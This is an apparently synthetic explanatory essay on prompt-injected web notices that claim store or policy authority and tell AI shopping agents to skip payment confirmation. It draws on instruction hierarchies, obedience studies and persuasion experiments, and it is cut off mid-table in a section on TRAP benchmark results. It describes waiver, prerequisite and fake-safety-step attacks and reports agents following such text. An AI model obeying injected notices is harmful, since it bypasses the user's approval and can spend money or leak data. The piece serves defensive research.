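# Injected notices that claim policy authority and tell AI agents to skip confirmation

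## Web agents, confirmation steps and notices that claim authority

A web agent is a language model that repeatedly reads a web page or screen, chooses an action such as a click, and has software carry it out. People use web agents for tasks such as ordering goods, booking travel and filling in forms. Because some of these tasks involve spending money or sharing personal data, developers often add a confirmation step, where the agent must wait for the user's approval before it acts.

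An agent on the open web reads text written by strangers, who can write for the agent instead of for human visitors. Some of them disguise their text as a policy, security or administrative message. Such a notice is most troublesome when it is about the confirmation step, because the writer can then try to persuade the agent that the next action doesn't need approval or has already been approved.

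A user might ask an agent to reorder one named item from one shop, for no more than a set price. At the checkout, the agent finds a notice claiming that store policy has suspended payment confirmation. No known experiment isolates this case, in which an overlay both claims policy authority and waives a confirmation. The evidence comes from closely related studies, including the TRAP benchmark for web agents and an experiment on consent approval.

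### How the loop runs

*A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) breaks the agent's loop into five steps. The agent captures an observation of the screen. The software combines that observation with the user's task, the agent's memory and the record of earlier steps. The model reasons about what to do next and issues a command, such as a click at some position or a string to type. An orchestrator, the ordinary program around the model, executes the command. The agent then observes the effect, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete.

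An agent can observe a page through a screenshot, an accessibility tree or the page's code. A model with vision can read anything displayed in a screenshot, including a box that sits on top of the page. An accessibility tree is a text outline of the page's elements (buttons, links, headings and their labels) that browsers produce for screen readers. The code contains more, including comments that browsers don't display. The form of observation therefore determines which notices reach the model. Words inside an image reach an agent that works from screenshots but may not reach one that works from the tree, and only an agent that reads the code sees its comments. Jones and colleagues worry about screenshots in particular, because filters for text input do not catch words that arrive as pixels.

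In the deployment that Jones and colleagues take as typical, the agent works inside the user's logged-in session, with the user's cookies and saved preferences, and doesn't have to log in again between tasks. When the agent clicks the payment button, the shop receives the click as if the user had made it. The agent also plans from a screenshot, and the page can change before the agent clicks.

### One context, several authors

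OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, and assistant messages from the model. Output from a program, such as the content of a web page, has the role "tool". When the model calls the browser, the software adds the result to the list as a tool message and runs the model again on the updated list. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

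The application sets the role of each message, so the author of a web page cannot edit the role field to mark the page as "system". But software turns the messages into tokens, small fragments of text, before the model processes them as a single sequence that contains both the user's order and the shop's page. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, traces the whole problem to this design, in which any sequence of tokens in the context can in principle influence the model's next action.

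They write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message and d the data, meaning web pages, retrieved documents and other tool output. The model should follow s and u and treat d as mere content. In a direct prompt injection the attacker is the user and writes into u. An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions that somebody who is neither the user nor the operator has placed in d. The attacker looks for a text x that makes success as likely as possible, in symbols

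sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where R is the model's response, O the attacker's objective and JUDGE a fixed yes-or-no test of whether R achieves O against the rules in force. Experimenters estimate a probability of this kind when they report an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent does what the injected text asks. In the shop, s contains the instruction to ask before paying, u contains the order, and the notice sits in d.

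People often confuse injected notices with jailbreaks. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training to extract content that the model would otherwise refuse to produce. An attacker who injects a notice is overriding an instruction from someone who had the right to give it. The resulting action may be one the model would not refuse, such as paying for groceries, so training against harmful content offers little protection here.

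Injections now appear on real websites. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a Google measurement in which malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan's rate is about one injection per 100,000 addresses, so any single page is unlikely to contain one, but agents visit many pages and attackers can choose popular ones.

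### Where a confirmation can sit

A developer can write a rule into the system prompt, or train it into the model, that the agent should request approval before any purchase. The model then determines whether a given click counts as a purchase and whether approval is still necessary. According to Jones and colleagues, heuristics inside the model typically trigger the request, so enforcement varies from one run to the next. Everything in the context, including page text, affects those heuristics. An attacker can present a risky step as harmless or urgent, or split one sensitive action into several steps that each seem too small to require approval.

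The software around the model can also enforce confirmation. For example, an orchestrator can hold every payment until the user presses a button in the orchestrator's own window. Page text cannot affect this rule if ordinary code enforces it using facts the code checks itself, such as the site's address or the amount due. But page text can still interfere if the software relies on the model to flag sensitive actions or to write the summary the user reads before approving. Jones and colleagues add that current systems have no mechanism for checking that the agent then does what the user approved.

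Websites also have confirmation dialogues, such as the "Are you sure?" box shown to customers. Whoever controls the page can remove, reword or imitate this dialogue. Someone who can only post a product review cannot, but the review still enters the agent's context alongside the dialogue. Even when nobody has tampered with it, the dialogue is weak evidence of consent, because shops designed it for human visitors, whose click expressed a decision, and an agent can click it without consulting anyone.

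Finally, the service that completes the action can require approval, as when a bank demands a one-time code before it releases a payment. Text on a shop's page can't change the bank's rule, but it can influence the agent that answers the bank. An agent that can open the mailbox where the code arrives could pass the check without the user. Jones and colleagues point out that such services cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the user's, because the agent uses the user's session and privileges. They recommend that payments and account changes require the user to log in again, and that agents carry limited, revocable tokens instead of the user's standing credentials.

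The notice in the shop relies on the agent confusing these places. A store can suspend its own confirmation dialogue, and may have done so, but it has no power over the developer's instruction to the agent, the orchestrator's rules or the bank's. "Payment confirmation" could refer to any of the four, so an agent that does not check which one is meant may apply the store's policy to a promise made to the user.

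### Waivers, prerequisites and extra steps

Notices that claim authority over confirmation come in three forms. One is the waiver, as in the shop example, which says that confirmation no longer applies or that the user has already given it. The waiver targets the model's decision to ask. If it works, the agent doesn't ask the user to confirm, and the user may not notice that a question is missing.

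An injected notice can present an approval as a prerequisite. It claims that the agent cannot continue until it accepts some terms, grants a permission or acknowledges a policy. Even an agent that would not obey a stranger has a reason to take this extra step, because it is trying to finish the task and real websites often require visitors to click through boxes that look the same to it, such as cookie banners and terms of sale. The agent may therefore grant an approval that the user should have considered first.

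The remaining form of notice demands extra "safety" steps, such as verifying the account or checking personal details on another page, and these steps cause the harm. In an OpenAI example from outside shopping, a user asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit and gives her income and social security number. The assistant finds a page that recommends an instant check through a link that would send both numbers to an unknown site. OpenAI wants the assistant to ignore the link and look for a legitimate source. Training an agent to be wary of text that lowers safeguards does not alert it to this kind of notice, which appears to add them.

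### The order of authority

Developers have written policies that address this. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source, and those from a higher level override those from a lower one. At the top are "root" rules, which appear only in the Model Spec and which no message can override. Next come system instructions from OpenAI, then instructions from the developer, then those from the user, and finally "guidelines", which are defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI says that tool output, quoted text, images and file attachments have "no authority by default", so the model should treat any instructions inside them as information.

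Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also puts itself first, operators (the businesses that build on its models) second and users third. It calls this "not a strict hierarchy", since users have some entitlements that an operator cannot remove. The two companies agree on web content. Claude should treat instructions in tool results, documents and search results as information, and take their presence into account when deciding how to act for the people it serves. Anthropic also asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, because people may imitate the company to manipulate the model.

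The rule that matters most for notices, which Damianakis and Psounis distil from OpenAI's Model Spec, is that text from a lower channel must not by default override a higher instruction, however authoritative its wording. Authority depends on the channel, so a web page has no extra authority because it bears the name of the bank, the shop or the AI company itself. OpenAI also tells the model not to let commands, moral appeals or logical arguments in lower-ranking content change how it interprets higher-ranking rules.

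That rule applies only "by default" because users can give a page or file authority. For example, somebody who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI's rough guidance for such cases is that the model should ignore instructions plainly unrelated to the task, follow those that the user plainly intended and that carry little risk, and ask when the user might have intended them but the consequences could be serious.

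One of the company's worked examples resembles an authority-claiming notice. A user tells the assistant to apply the new security procedures on their firm's internal wiki. An attacker has altered the page to include, among ordinary policy updates, directives to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The desired response is to name the suspicious items and ask the user to confirm them. Because the user did delegate authority to the page, the assistant cannot decide by the channel's rank alone and has to recognise from the content that something is wrong.

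The shop is a case between a random page and that wiki. By sending the agent to order there, the user has implicitly accepted the shop's directions on how to order, such as which form to complete and which delivery options exist. A notice about payment confirmation appears on the same page in the same tone. The user has not given the shop authority over whether the agent should ask before spending money, but to recognize this, the model must distinguish the page's instructions on how to order from its instructions on confirmation.

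These rankings are also goals. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec a target, usually up to three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that its production models do not yet fully follow it. Training lags behind revisions, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, and cannot cover every situation. The words "no authority" in the Spec therefore describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and readers need test results to know how often the models behave that way.

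### Claims in prose and counterfeit formats

*SoK* distinguishes two ways an attacker can claim authority. Its taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by how the text reaches the model or what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis start from a simplified picture in which a model makes six decisions about a piece of text before acting on it. Each decision depends on one feature of the text, and each class of technique changes one of these features while keeping the request the same.

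A notice that claims authority can belong to class F4 (social engineering), class F2 (structural spoofing), or both. It belongs to F4 if the writer states in ordinary prose that it is an official notice, because that supplies a reason to comply. It belongs to F2 if the writer imitates the format of a trusted channel, with a counterfeit role tag, a fabricated tool result or a data field that presents the text as a notice to the model, because that falsifies the apparent source. An example from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, does both. Its prose is written as if it came from the user, it sits inside a tag that marks it as a notice, and it requires another action before the user's task can go ahead. It resembles the prerequisite form, but it claims the user's authority instead of a policy's.

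Developers can counter structural spoofing by marking off untrusted text so that nothing inside it passes for a system message. This doesn't stop a plain sentence whose writer claims to speak for the store. Damianakis and Psounis list training models to resist persuasion and verifying authority outside the prompt as defenses against F4.

To measure how common each class is, they gathered twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 attack instructions and had a language model label 8,663 of them. One author labelled 300 independently and agreed closely with the model on the classes (a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). The table gives the percentage of texts that show each class. The columns add up to more than 100 because a text can show several classes.

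| Class | What the attacker changes | Thirteen benchmarks (4,663 texts) | BrowseSafe only (1,079) | LLMail-Inject sample (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | 99.2 | 99 | 99 |
| F2 Structural spoofing | the apparent source | 35.3 | 33 | 76 |
| F3 Obfuscation | how legible the text is | 5.4 | 5 | 69 |
| F4 Social engineering | the reason to comply | 29.5 | 82 | 67 |
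| F5 Scenario framing | the situation or role | 13.6 | 51 | 4 |
| F6 Output coercion | the form of the response | 8.4 | 5 | 12 |

BrowseSafe, one of the thirteen benchmarks, is the closest of these sources to the shop because it consists of attacks on browser agents. Its share of social engineering is far above the average, and by calculation it supplies nearly two thirds of all the F4 texts in the benchmark column. The share varies widely among the other benchmarks. Social engineering appears in 89% of AgentDojo's 36 texts but in 0% of the 2,000 from ASB, the largest of the thirteen, so testing a defence on ASB alone shows almost nothing about how it handles such attacks. In the LLMail-Inject competition, people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attempts to its defences. They used both F2 and F4 more than twice as often as the benchmark authors did, though this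 is a single competition, about email, and most entries failed.

None of these figures measures how often authority claims appear. F4 also includes emotional appeals, urgency, pretexts, social proof and several other kinds of persuasion, so 82% is only an upper limit for authority claims in BrowseSafe. When Damianakis and Psounis grouped the texts by similarity, though, the authority claim was among the four dominant techniques in the group that consists mainly of BrowseSafe texts. The corpus also reflects what dataset makers chose to write. Of thirteen publicly disclosed real incidents, five involved structural spoofing and only two involved social engineering. That sample is small, but it is a reason not to assume the 82% holds for the open web.

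Notices about confirmation also have no class of their own. A claim that the user has already consented is F4, a claim that the agent has entered a special operating mode is F5, and a flat prohibition on asking the user is F6. One BrowseSafe text combines F5 and F6 and is the closest to a waiver among the paper's printed examples. However, it cites an operating mode, while the shop's notice cites a policy.

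### The order in the shop

The agent starts with two instructions that have authority. Its developer has told it to ask before paying, and the user has told it to buy a particular item from this shop for no more than a set price. The agent opens the shop's page, which the software adds to the context as tool output. It then finds the item, compares the price with the limit and puts the item in the basket. The user has clearly authorised all of these steps.

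At the checkout, the next screenshot includes a notice about store policy in a box in the shop's colours. The notice is written in prose, so its claim is F4. A counterfeit system tag around it would add F2. With or without the tag, the box is web content and ranks last. A model that behaves as its developer intends will treat the notice as information about the shop, perhaps that the shop's own confirmation dialogue will not appear. It will still stop to show the user the item, the seller and the total.

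Suppose the model gets this wrong and clicks the payment button. If the only confirmation step was in the model's instructions, the payment goes through. If the orchestrator holds back payments, it still opens its confirmation window despite the model's mistake. The shop's own dialogue doesn't help because the agent will click through it if it appears. A bank that requires a code stops the payment unless the agent can fetch the code.

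How much the user loses depends on what else is on the page. If the item and price are right, she loses only the chance to check them. The harm is greater if the seller has also added a subscription or changed the total, because the confirmation step would have given her a chance to catch it. Her price limit may not protect her, because it is a sentence in her request and depends on the same model that has just misjudged the notice. OpenAI suggests that platforms record such limits in structured fields for the tools the agent may use, the maximum cost and the latest time, so that the platform can enforce them. A payment above the limit would then fail regardless of how the model read the page.

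## How people respond to claimed authority and false security notices

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have measured how far people follow instructions from someone who appears to be in charge. AI developers and researchers now use this work to think about agents that obey text they should ignore. The two best-known results are that 65% of Stanley Milgram's volunteers gave what they believed were severe electric shocks, and that 21 of 22 nurses set out to give an overdose. Both figures fell steeply when experimenters changed the situation, and those changes are more useful for understanding agents than the original figures.

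### Milgram's baseline

In *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) reported on 40 men aged 20 to 50 who had volunteered for what they thought was a study of memory at Yale University. Each man met an accountant whom Milgram had trained to pose as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the accountant the "learner", and the experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in the next room. The teacher tested the learner on word pairs and, for each wrong answer, had to press the next switch up on an imitation shock generator. The 30 switches were marked from 15 to 450 volts, with labels from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock". The only real shock was a 45-volt sample that each teacher felt beforehand.

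At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then made no more sound. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If a teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, or "prods", to use in order, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Fourteen Yale psychology students read a description of the procedure and predicted, on average, that 1.2% of people would reach 450 volts. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men did, and none stopped before 300 volts. Many sweated, trembled or stuttered. Afterwards, the men rated the painfulness of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale, so they knew they appeared to be causing severe pain.

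The experimenter was a 31-year-old biology teacher in a grey technician's coat, pretending to be an expert. But a Yale researcher had actually put him in charge of a Yale experiment, and in that sense he was entitled to give instructions there. The shop's notice about payment confirmation has no such authority.

### When the authority left or lacked standing

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, most with 40 people and some with 20. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, checked the counts against his data sheets in the Yale archive and pooled 21 versions. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6%) went to 450 volts. The table gives the versions most relevant to authority.

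| Version | Went to 450 volts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter in the room, learner's cries audible | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Experimenter leaves, having told the teacher to carry on | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Experimenter leaves a fellow volunteer in charge of shock levels | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Fellow volunteer suggests shock levels without being in charge | 4 of 20 | 20% |
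| Teacher chooses the shock level himself | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Two experimenters give conflicting directions | 4 of 20 | 20% |

The recorded instructions come closest to a written notice, because the teacher could not question a recording and nobody was watching him. Fewer people obeyed than with the experimenter in the room, though more than a third still did. (The gap between 15 and 9 in the two versions without an experimenter could easily be chance in groups of 40.)

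Textbooks often cite the version in which 4 of 20 participants obeyed a fellow volunteer to show that people don't obey someone without standing. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry doubt this, because the volunteer also gave no firm direction, and 11 of 20 participants followed him when the experimenter had put him in charge. In their statistical model, the strongest influence on obedience was whether anyone explicitly directed participants to increase the shocks. Obedience was slightly higher when the authority lacked legitimacy, though they think this result may be unreliable. Milgram also repeated the study away from Yale, in a shabby office in Bridgeport, where 19 of 40 participants went to the end. In the pooled data, the setting made no reliable difference. They conclude that earlier accounts may have overestimated the influence of prestige and legitimacy.

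That conclusion needs some care because the experimenter had put the volunteer in charge, so the volunteer's authority was real. The situation is more like a user telling an agent to follow a company wiki than a stranger posting a notice on a web page.

Like participants in the version with two experimenters, an agent at the checkout has conflicting instructions, one from its developer and one from the notice. Scientific American reports that nobody in this version went to 450 volts. The count of 4 of 20 comes from the second part of the experiment, since the first part ended at 150 volts. On either count, one authority saying "stop" undid most of the other's influence. But both experimenters were present and had equal rank, while an agent has to work out which of its instructions has any authority.

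These experiments are old and have flaws. Tape recordings show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prods, and some participants doubted that the shocks were real. But the basic effect has not disappeared. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) used a shorter version that ended at 150 volts, and 36 of the 40 people in Milgram's original role pressed every switch.

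### An order by telephone

In 1966, Charles Hofling and colleagues tested how nurses in a working hospital responded to claimed authority. Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* describes the design and reviews the later evidence. A researcher who called himself Dr Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He asked each nurse to find a drug called Astroten, which was actually a placebo. The label gave a maximum daily dose of 10 mg, but he told her to give a patient 20 mg. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the authorisation form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

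The form was a confirmation step, and an unverified caller told the nurse that it could wait, so this experiment is the closest human counterpart to a notice that waives approval. The order also broke other rules, because the hospital did not allow nurses to give medication on a telephone instruction, the drug was not on the ward's stock list, and the dose was twice the printed limit. All but one of the nurses set out to give the drug, and a hidden observer stopped them before they reached the patient.

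Hofling's team also described the situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. This second group was mostly students, and no one in it had a caller on the line or anything at stake, so the contrast is weaker evidence that professionals overrate their own independence than people commonly assume.

In interviews afterwards, about half of the 21 nurses said they had not noticed that the dose was too high. The others had noticed but assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. "Obedience" therefore covers at least two different failures here, failing to check the dose and assuming that the caller knew better. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became annoyed when a nurse refused. A rule prohibited such orders, but people on the wards had been bending it for years.

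In 1977 Rank and Jacobson telephoned 18 nurses with another order for an overdose. This time the caller used the name of a real physician the nurses knew, the drug was Valium, which they also knew, and they could consult colleagues. Only 2 of the 18 prepared to give it. The researchers concluded that nurses who know a drug's toxic effects and can interact normally won't give an overdose merely because a doctor orders it. But because they changed three things at once, the results don't show which changes mattered.

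A later simulation suggests that having colleagues present isn't enough to stop people from following an incorrect order. In Delaloye and colleagues (2020), an actor playing a senior physician gave 48 paediatric resuscitation teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 teams followed it. Teams were more likely to follow it if their members challenged one another poorly or if the physician was more domineering.

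### Orders and reasons

Milgram explained that people who obey enter an "agentic state", seeing themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feeling responsible. Jerry Burger's work gave psychologists reason to doubt part of this explanation. Jarrett (2011), in *Rethinking Milgram's obedience studies*, explains that Burger found a way to repeat the experiment without putting people through all of it. He stopped at 150 volts, where participants first heard the learner cry out, because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the maximum. In Burger's replication, published in 2009, 70% of participants were willing to go further, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s.

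Burger and two colleagues then examined what happened after each prod. Of the participants who heard "Please continue", 64% continued. This fell to 46% after "The experiment requires that you continue" and 10% after the third prod, which called continuing absolutely essential. The fourth prod, that they had no choice, is the only one that is plainly an order, and nobody continued after hearing it.

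Only people who had already resisted three prods heard the fourth, so its failure may reflect who was left rather than its wording. *Nothing by mere authority*, by Haslam, Reicher and Birney (a different Haslam), tested the wording of the prods separately from their order. It asked 100 people online to choose a negative word for each of 30 pictures of groups, beginning with the Ku Klux Klan and ending with a family in a park. Each participant saw only one of the four prods, repeated after every picture. Participants told that the experiment required them to continue got through more pictures than those told "Please continue" or that they had no other choice.

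The three psychologists take this as support for "engaged followership", the idea that people continue because they identify with a project and the people leading it, in this case science. The Psychologist has called it the most prominent contemporary theory of Milgram's results. Participants' own explanations also support it. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, an experiment with real shocks, participants who had never disobeyed explained why in their own words, and "for science" came up 31 times out of 70.

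The picture experiment can't show that people responded to the appeal to science in particular. Independent raters had judged how much each prod referred to scientific requirements and how much it justified continuing, and the two ratings were perfectly correlated, so any stated reason might have worked as well. The groups were also small, at 25 people each, and insulting a photograph is a mild act. Still, the result counts against the idea that people respond most to the bluntest command.

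Burger's team also found that participants who spoke as if they were responsible for their own actions were the least likely to pass 150 volts, which matters for approvals. Concern for the learner made no such difference. In both Milgram's and Burger's experiments, the experimenter told participants who asked about responsibility that he was the one responsible. Dr Smith's promise to sign the form may have had a similar effect on the nurses, although nobody asked them about it.

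Authority is one of the seven principles of persuasion in the psychologist Robert Cialdini's book *Influence*. People tend to follow a request when it appears to come from, or agree with, a credible expert or official. The principle covers deference to knowledge as well as to rank. It depends on how the source appears, and appearances such as a uniform or a shop's colours are easy to borrow. Bickman found in 1974 that people obeyed a man in a guard's uniform more than one in civilian clothes, whether or not he was watching them.

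### Fake alerts, help desks and consent screens

Fraudsters use the appearance of authority against ordinary computer users. A fake virus alert is a web page that imitates a warning from the operating system or an antivirus program. It may fill the screen, sound an alarm and display a telephone number. Anyone who calls reaches a technical-support scammer posing as a technician. The scammer asks for remote access to the computer, presents harmless log entries as signs of infection, and charges for a repair or looks for a way into the caller's bank account.

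The caller usually has to approve several prompts, which may include one from the operating system to install the remote-access program and one from the program to share the screen. These prompts are genuine, and the fraudster doesn't have to remove them because the caller believes the repair depends on approving them. The scam is the human version of a notice that demands an extra "safety" step. It also fits the later reading of Milgram better than the older one, since the caller is pursuing her own goal, a clean computer, and the fraudster has given her a false reason to hand over control.

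Consent phishing obtains the victim's approval on a genuine page. Google, Microsoft and other providers let people connect outside applications to their accounts through OAuth, a standard that grants an application access without giving it the password. The attacker controls one of these applications and gives the victim a pretext for connecting it, such as a security review or a shared document. The victim logs in at the provider's real site and sees its real permission screen. If she accepts, the provider issues the application a token that lets it read her mail or files.

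The usual advice to check the site's address doesn't help her, because the address is correct. A one-time login code doesn't help either, because she enters it herself. The application can keep its access after she changes her password, until she or an administrator revokes the permission. She needed to examine the application's name and the permissions it requested, but people read such screens less carefully the more of them they see, an effect called habituation.

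An attacker can use a prerequisite notice to seek the same approval from an agent, which could accept on the permission screen without the user ever seeing the question.

### Persuasion principles tried on language models

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, including Cialdini, tested whether his principles of persuasion also work on language models (*Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, *PNAS*, 2026). They chose three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Every request was for help making a regulated drug or chemical, which the models are supposed to refuse. The team picked six substances after a pilot so that the models would neither always refuse nor always comply.

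For each of the seven principles, the researchers wrote a pair of prompts, one that used the principle and a control of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. Another language model rated each answer as a refusal, partial help or full help, and its ratings agreed well with those of two human judges.

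Compliance averaged 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive prompts. Appeals to authority alone raised it from 25% to 35% across 18,000 conversations. Commitment, in which the model first answered an easier request of the same kind, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles on these figures, because the effects depended heavily on how they had worded each one. Still, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

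The authority prompt had little in common with a policy notice. In the illustrated example, the model plays a chemistry student, and either Marie Curie or an unknown woman asks it the question. Curie has expertise but no power to suspend a rule, and her famous name may have had other effects, such as making the scene read more like fiction. The prompt also came from the user, which makes it a jailbreak rather than an injection, and the model only had to answer a question, while a web agent has to act. The experiment is good evidence that a claim of standing can change what a model does, but the ten-point increase is a poor guide to how often a notice at a checkout would succeed. The TRAP benchmark is a closer test because it reports results for web agents by persuasion principle.

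Newer models seem harder to persuade. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary study, tested GPT-4o mini, an older model that doesn't reason before answering. Over 28,000 conversations, persuasion raised its compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%, an increase of almost 39 points, compared with 16 in the later study. The two studies aren't fully comparable, because one of the two requests in the first was for an insult, which is easier to obtain than drug chemistry. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's publication, nevertheless presents the difference as good news. The newer models' written reasoning sometimes included a description of the tactic (in one case, that the user was trying to butter the model up), but the persuasive prompts still worked more often than the controls.

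### The worker with capped refunds

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the comparison with people to injected text. According to the company, early injections could be as simple as adding direct instructions for AI agents to a Wikipedia article. As models became less likely to follow such instructions, attackers began to borrow from social engineering, which manipulates people into giving up information or access.

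Its main example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and lists ordinary tasks about a restructuring, including a request to collect an employee's name and address. The writer claims that the reader's AI assistant has "full authorization" to process such data and tells it to submit the details to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time against ChatGPT.

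Of the cases so far, this is the closest to a notice that claims an approval already exists. But the 50% figure applies to the whole email and to a single user request. That request told the assistant to read the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new employee process, which gave it a reason to follow up on this kind of message. OpenAI reports no test of the same email without the claim of authorization, so how much the claim contributed is unknown.

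OpenAI concludes from the example that filters usually miss attacks of this kind. These filters, which many companies recommend, classify outside text as malicious or harmless before it reaches the agent. Recognising such an attack means recognising a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In this case, a filter would need information about whether the restructuring was real and who had approved what.

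OpenAI suggests thinking of the agent as a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for an employer but spends the day talking to strangers, some of whom lie about a missing refund or make threats. Employers train these workers and give them rules but still expect some to be fooled, so the computer system limits how much any customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends that developers ask what controls a human worker would need in the agent's position, and then build those. ChatGPT has a check that detects when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission.

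The advice applies even if agents and people give in for different reasons. A refund cap, for example, limits the loss whether a worker was frightened, careless or deceived. The comparison between people and agents is less reliable for predicting which agents will comply or for choosing a remedy.

Hofling's nurses expected trouble from doctors if they refused. Protection from retaliation might help a nurse speak up, but it has no obvious equivalent for an agent, which has no job to lose and no angry doctor to face. Milgram's men trembled but continued, and a model's compliance rate shows no such struggle. Meincke and colleagues suspect that models learned to defer from human writing, and that training on human ratings strengthened the pattern by rewarding polite and cooperative answers, though they say they don't know exactly why persuasion works. Even if they are right, a model may have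 learned to defer to experts as people do without having any of people's motives for deferring.

The percentages also measure different things. Milgram's 65% is a share of people, each of whom took part once, while OpenAI's 50% is how often one email worked against one product. An attack that works on half of all runs can succeed against any user of that product, whereas a confidence trick that fools half the population fails on the other half, at least for the moment. If the runs are independent, an attacker who tries twice against the same user has a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

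Rank and Jacobson's nurses knew the drug and the doctor's name, and they could ask a colleague. A web agent at an unfamiliar shop may have no record of how the shop normally takes payment and no way to find out who wrote the notice, and it often has no colleague to ask. It can still ask the user, who knows what she meant to buy and how much she was willing to pay, but the notice about payment confirmation tells it not to.

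## Why agents act on such notices

An agent that pays without asking because of a notice at the checkout could be making any of four mistakes. It may defer to text that sounds official, lose track of who wrote the text, mistake the notice for a step that the purchase requires, or click the most prominent button on the page. Developers need to know which mistake the agent is making because the remedies differ. For example, teaching a model to distrust official language would not help an agent that clicks the most prominent button.

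Several experiments help separate the four. Nearly all use notices that demand an extra step before the task can continue, either as a prerequisite or in the name of safety. None measures whether an agent skips a confirmation it should get from its user.

### What each explanation predicts

Meincke and colleagues suspect that models have learned deference from human writing. If so, a notice that claims authority should succeed more often than one that gives a different reason for the same request.

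A model that loses track of who wrote which text gives text on a page the same weight as the user's order. The tone of the page text should then make little difference, so a blunt command should work about as well as an official notice. An honest label such as "advertisement" should also have little effect, because the model isn't using information about where the text came from. Models that do use this information should resist much better.

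An agent that mistakes the notice for part of its task is trying to do what the user wants. It will probably follow the notice more often when the notice mentions what the user asked for, and less often when the agent can see how to finish the task without the extra step.

If agents are simply drawn to buttons, the same words should succeed far more often on a button than on a link, and the wording should hardly matter. Even a large blank box should attract clicks.

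More than one of these explanations can apply to the same click. In particular, a model that defers to a notice's false authority has also mistaken who wrote it, since the model would have no reason to defer if it kept in mind that the writer was a stranger.

### TRAP and its six models

The most detailed evidence comes from *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. TRAP tests agents on 18 ordinary tasks, such as finding the room number for an event or collecting complaints from restaurant reviews. The tasks take place on copies of six websites: Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The agents worked from the accessibility tree and had at most 35 steps.

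Korgul and colleagues built each attack by combining one of Cialdini's seven principles of persuasion, which gave the agent a reason to click, with one of five techniques from jailbreak research. That makes 35 texts, and pairing each with 18 tasks gives 630 combinations per model. They placed the text where a stranger could plausibly write, such as a review or the location field of an event. It included a button or link to an outside site, and the attack succeeded if the agent clicked it. The test stopped there because whoever runs the site controls what the agent reads next.

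The authority text is a prerequisite notice disguised as an administrative policy announcement. It presents accepting some terms as a legal condition for viewing the page.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
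| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Of 3,780 attacks, 948 (25%) succeeded. A failed attack doesn't always mean that the agent recognized the text as an attack. Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest attack success rate, but it completed so few ordinary tasks that it may often have failed to click because it lacked the skill. In 639 runs, agents used up all their steps after encountering the text, apparently stuck in loops. The models date from February to August 2025. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, but in a sample of 120 combinations, success rates differed by less than 3% across three runs.

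### Authority compared with other reasons

Each principle of persuasion appears in 540 runs and each manipulation method in 756, so the published counts convert directly into success rates.

| What the text contained | Successes | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| *Principle of persuasion* | | |
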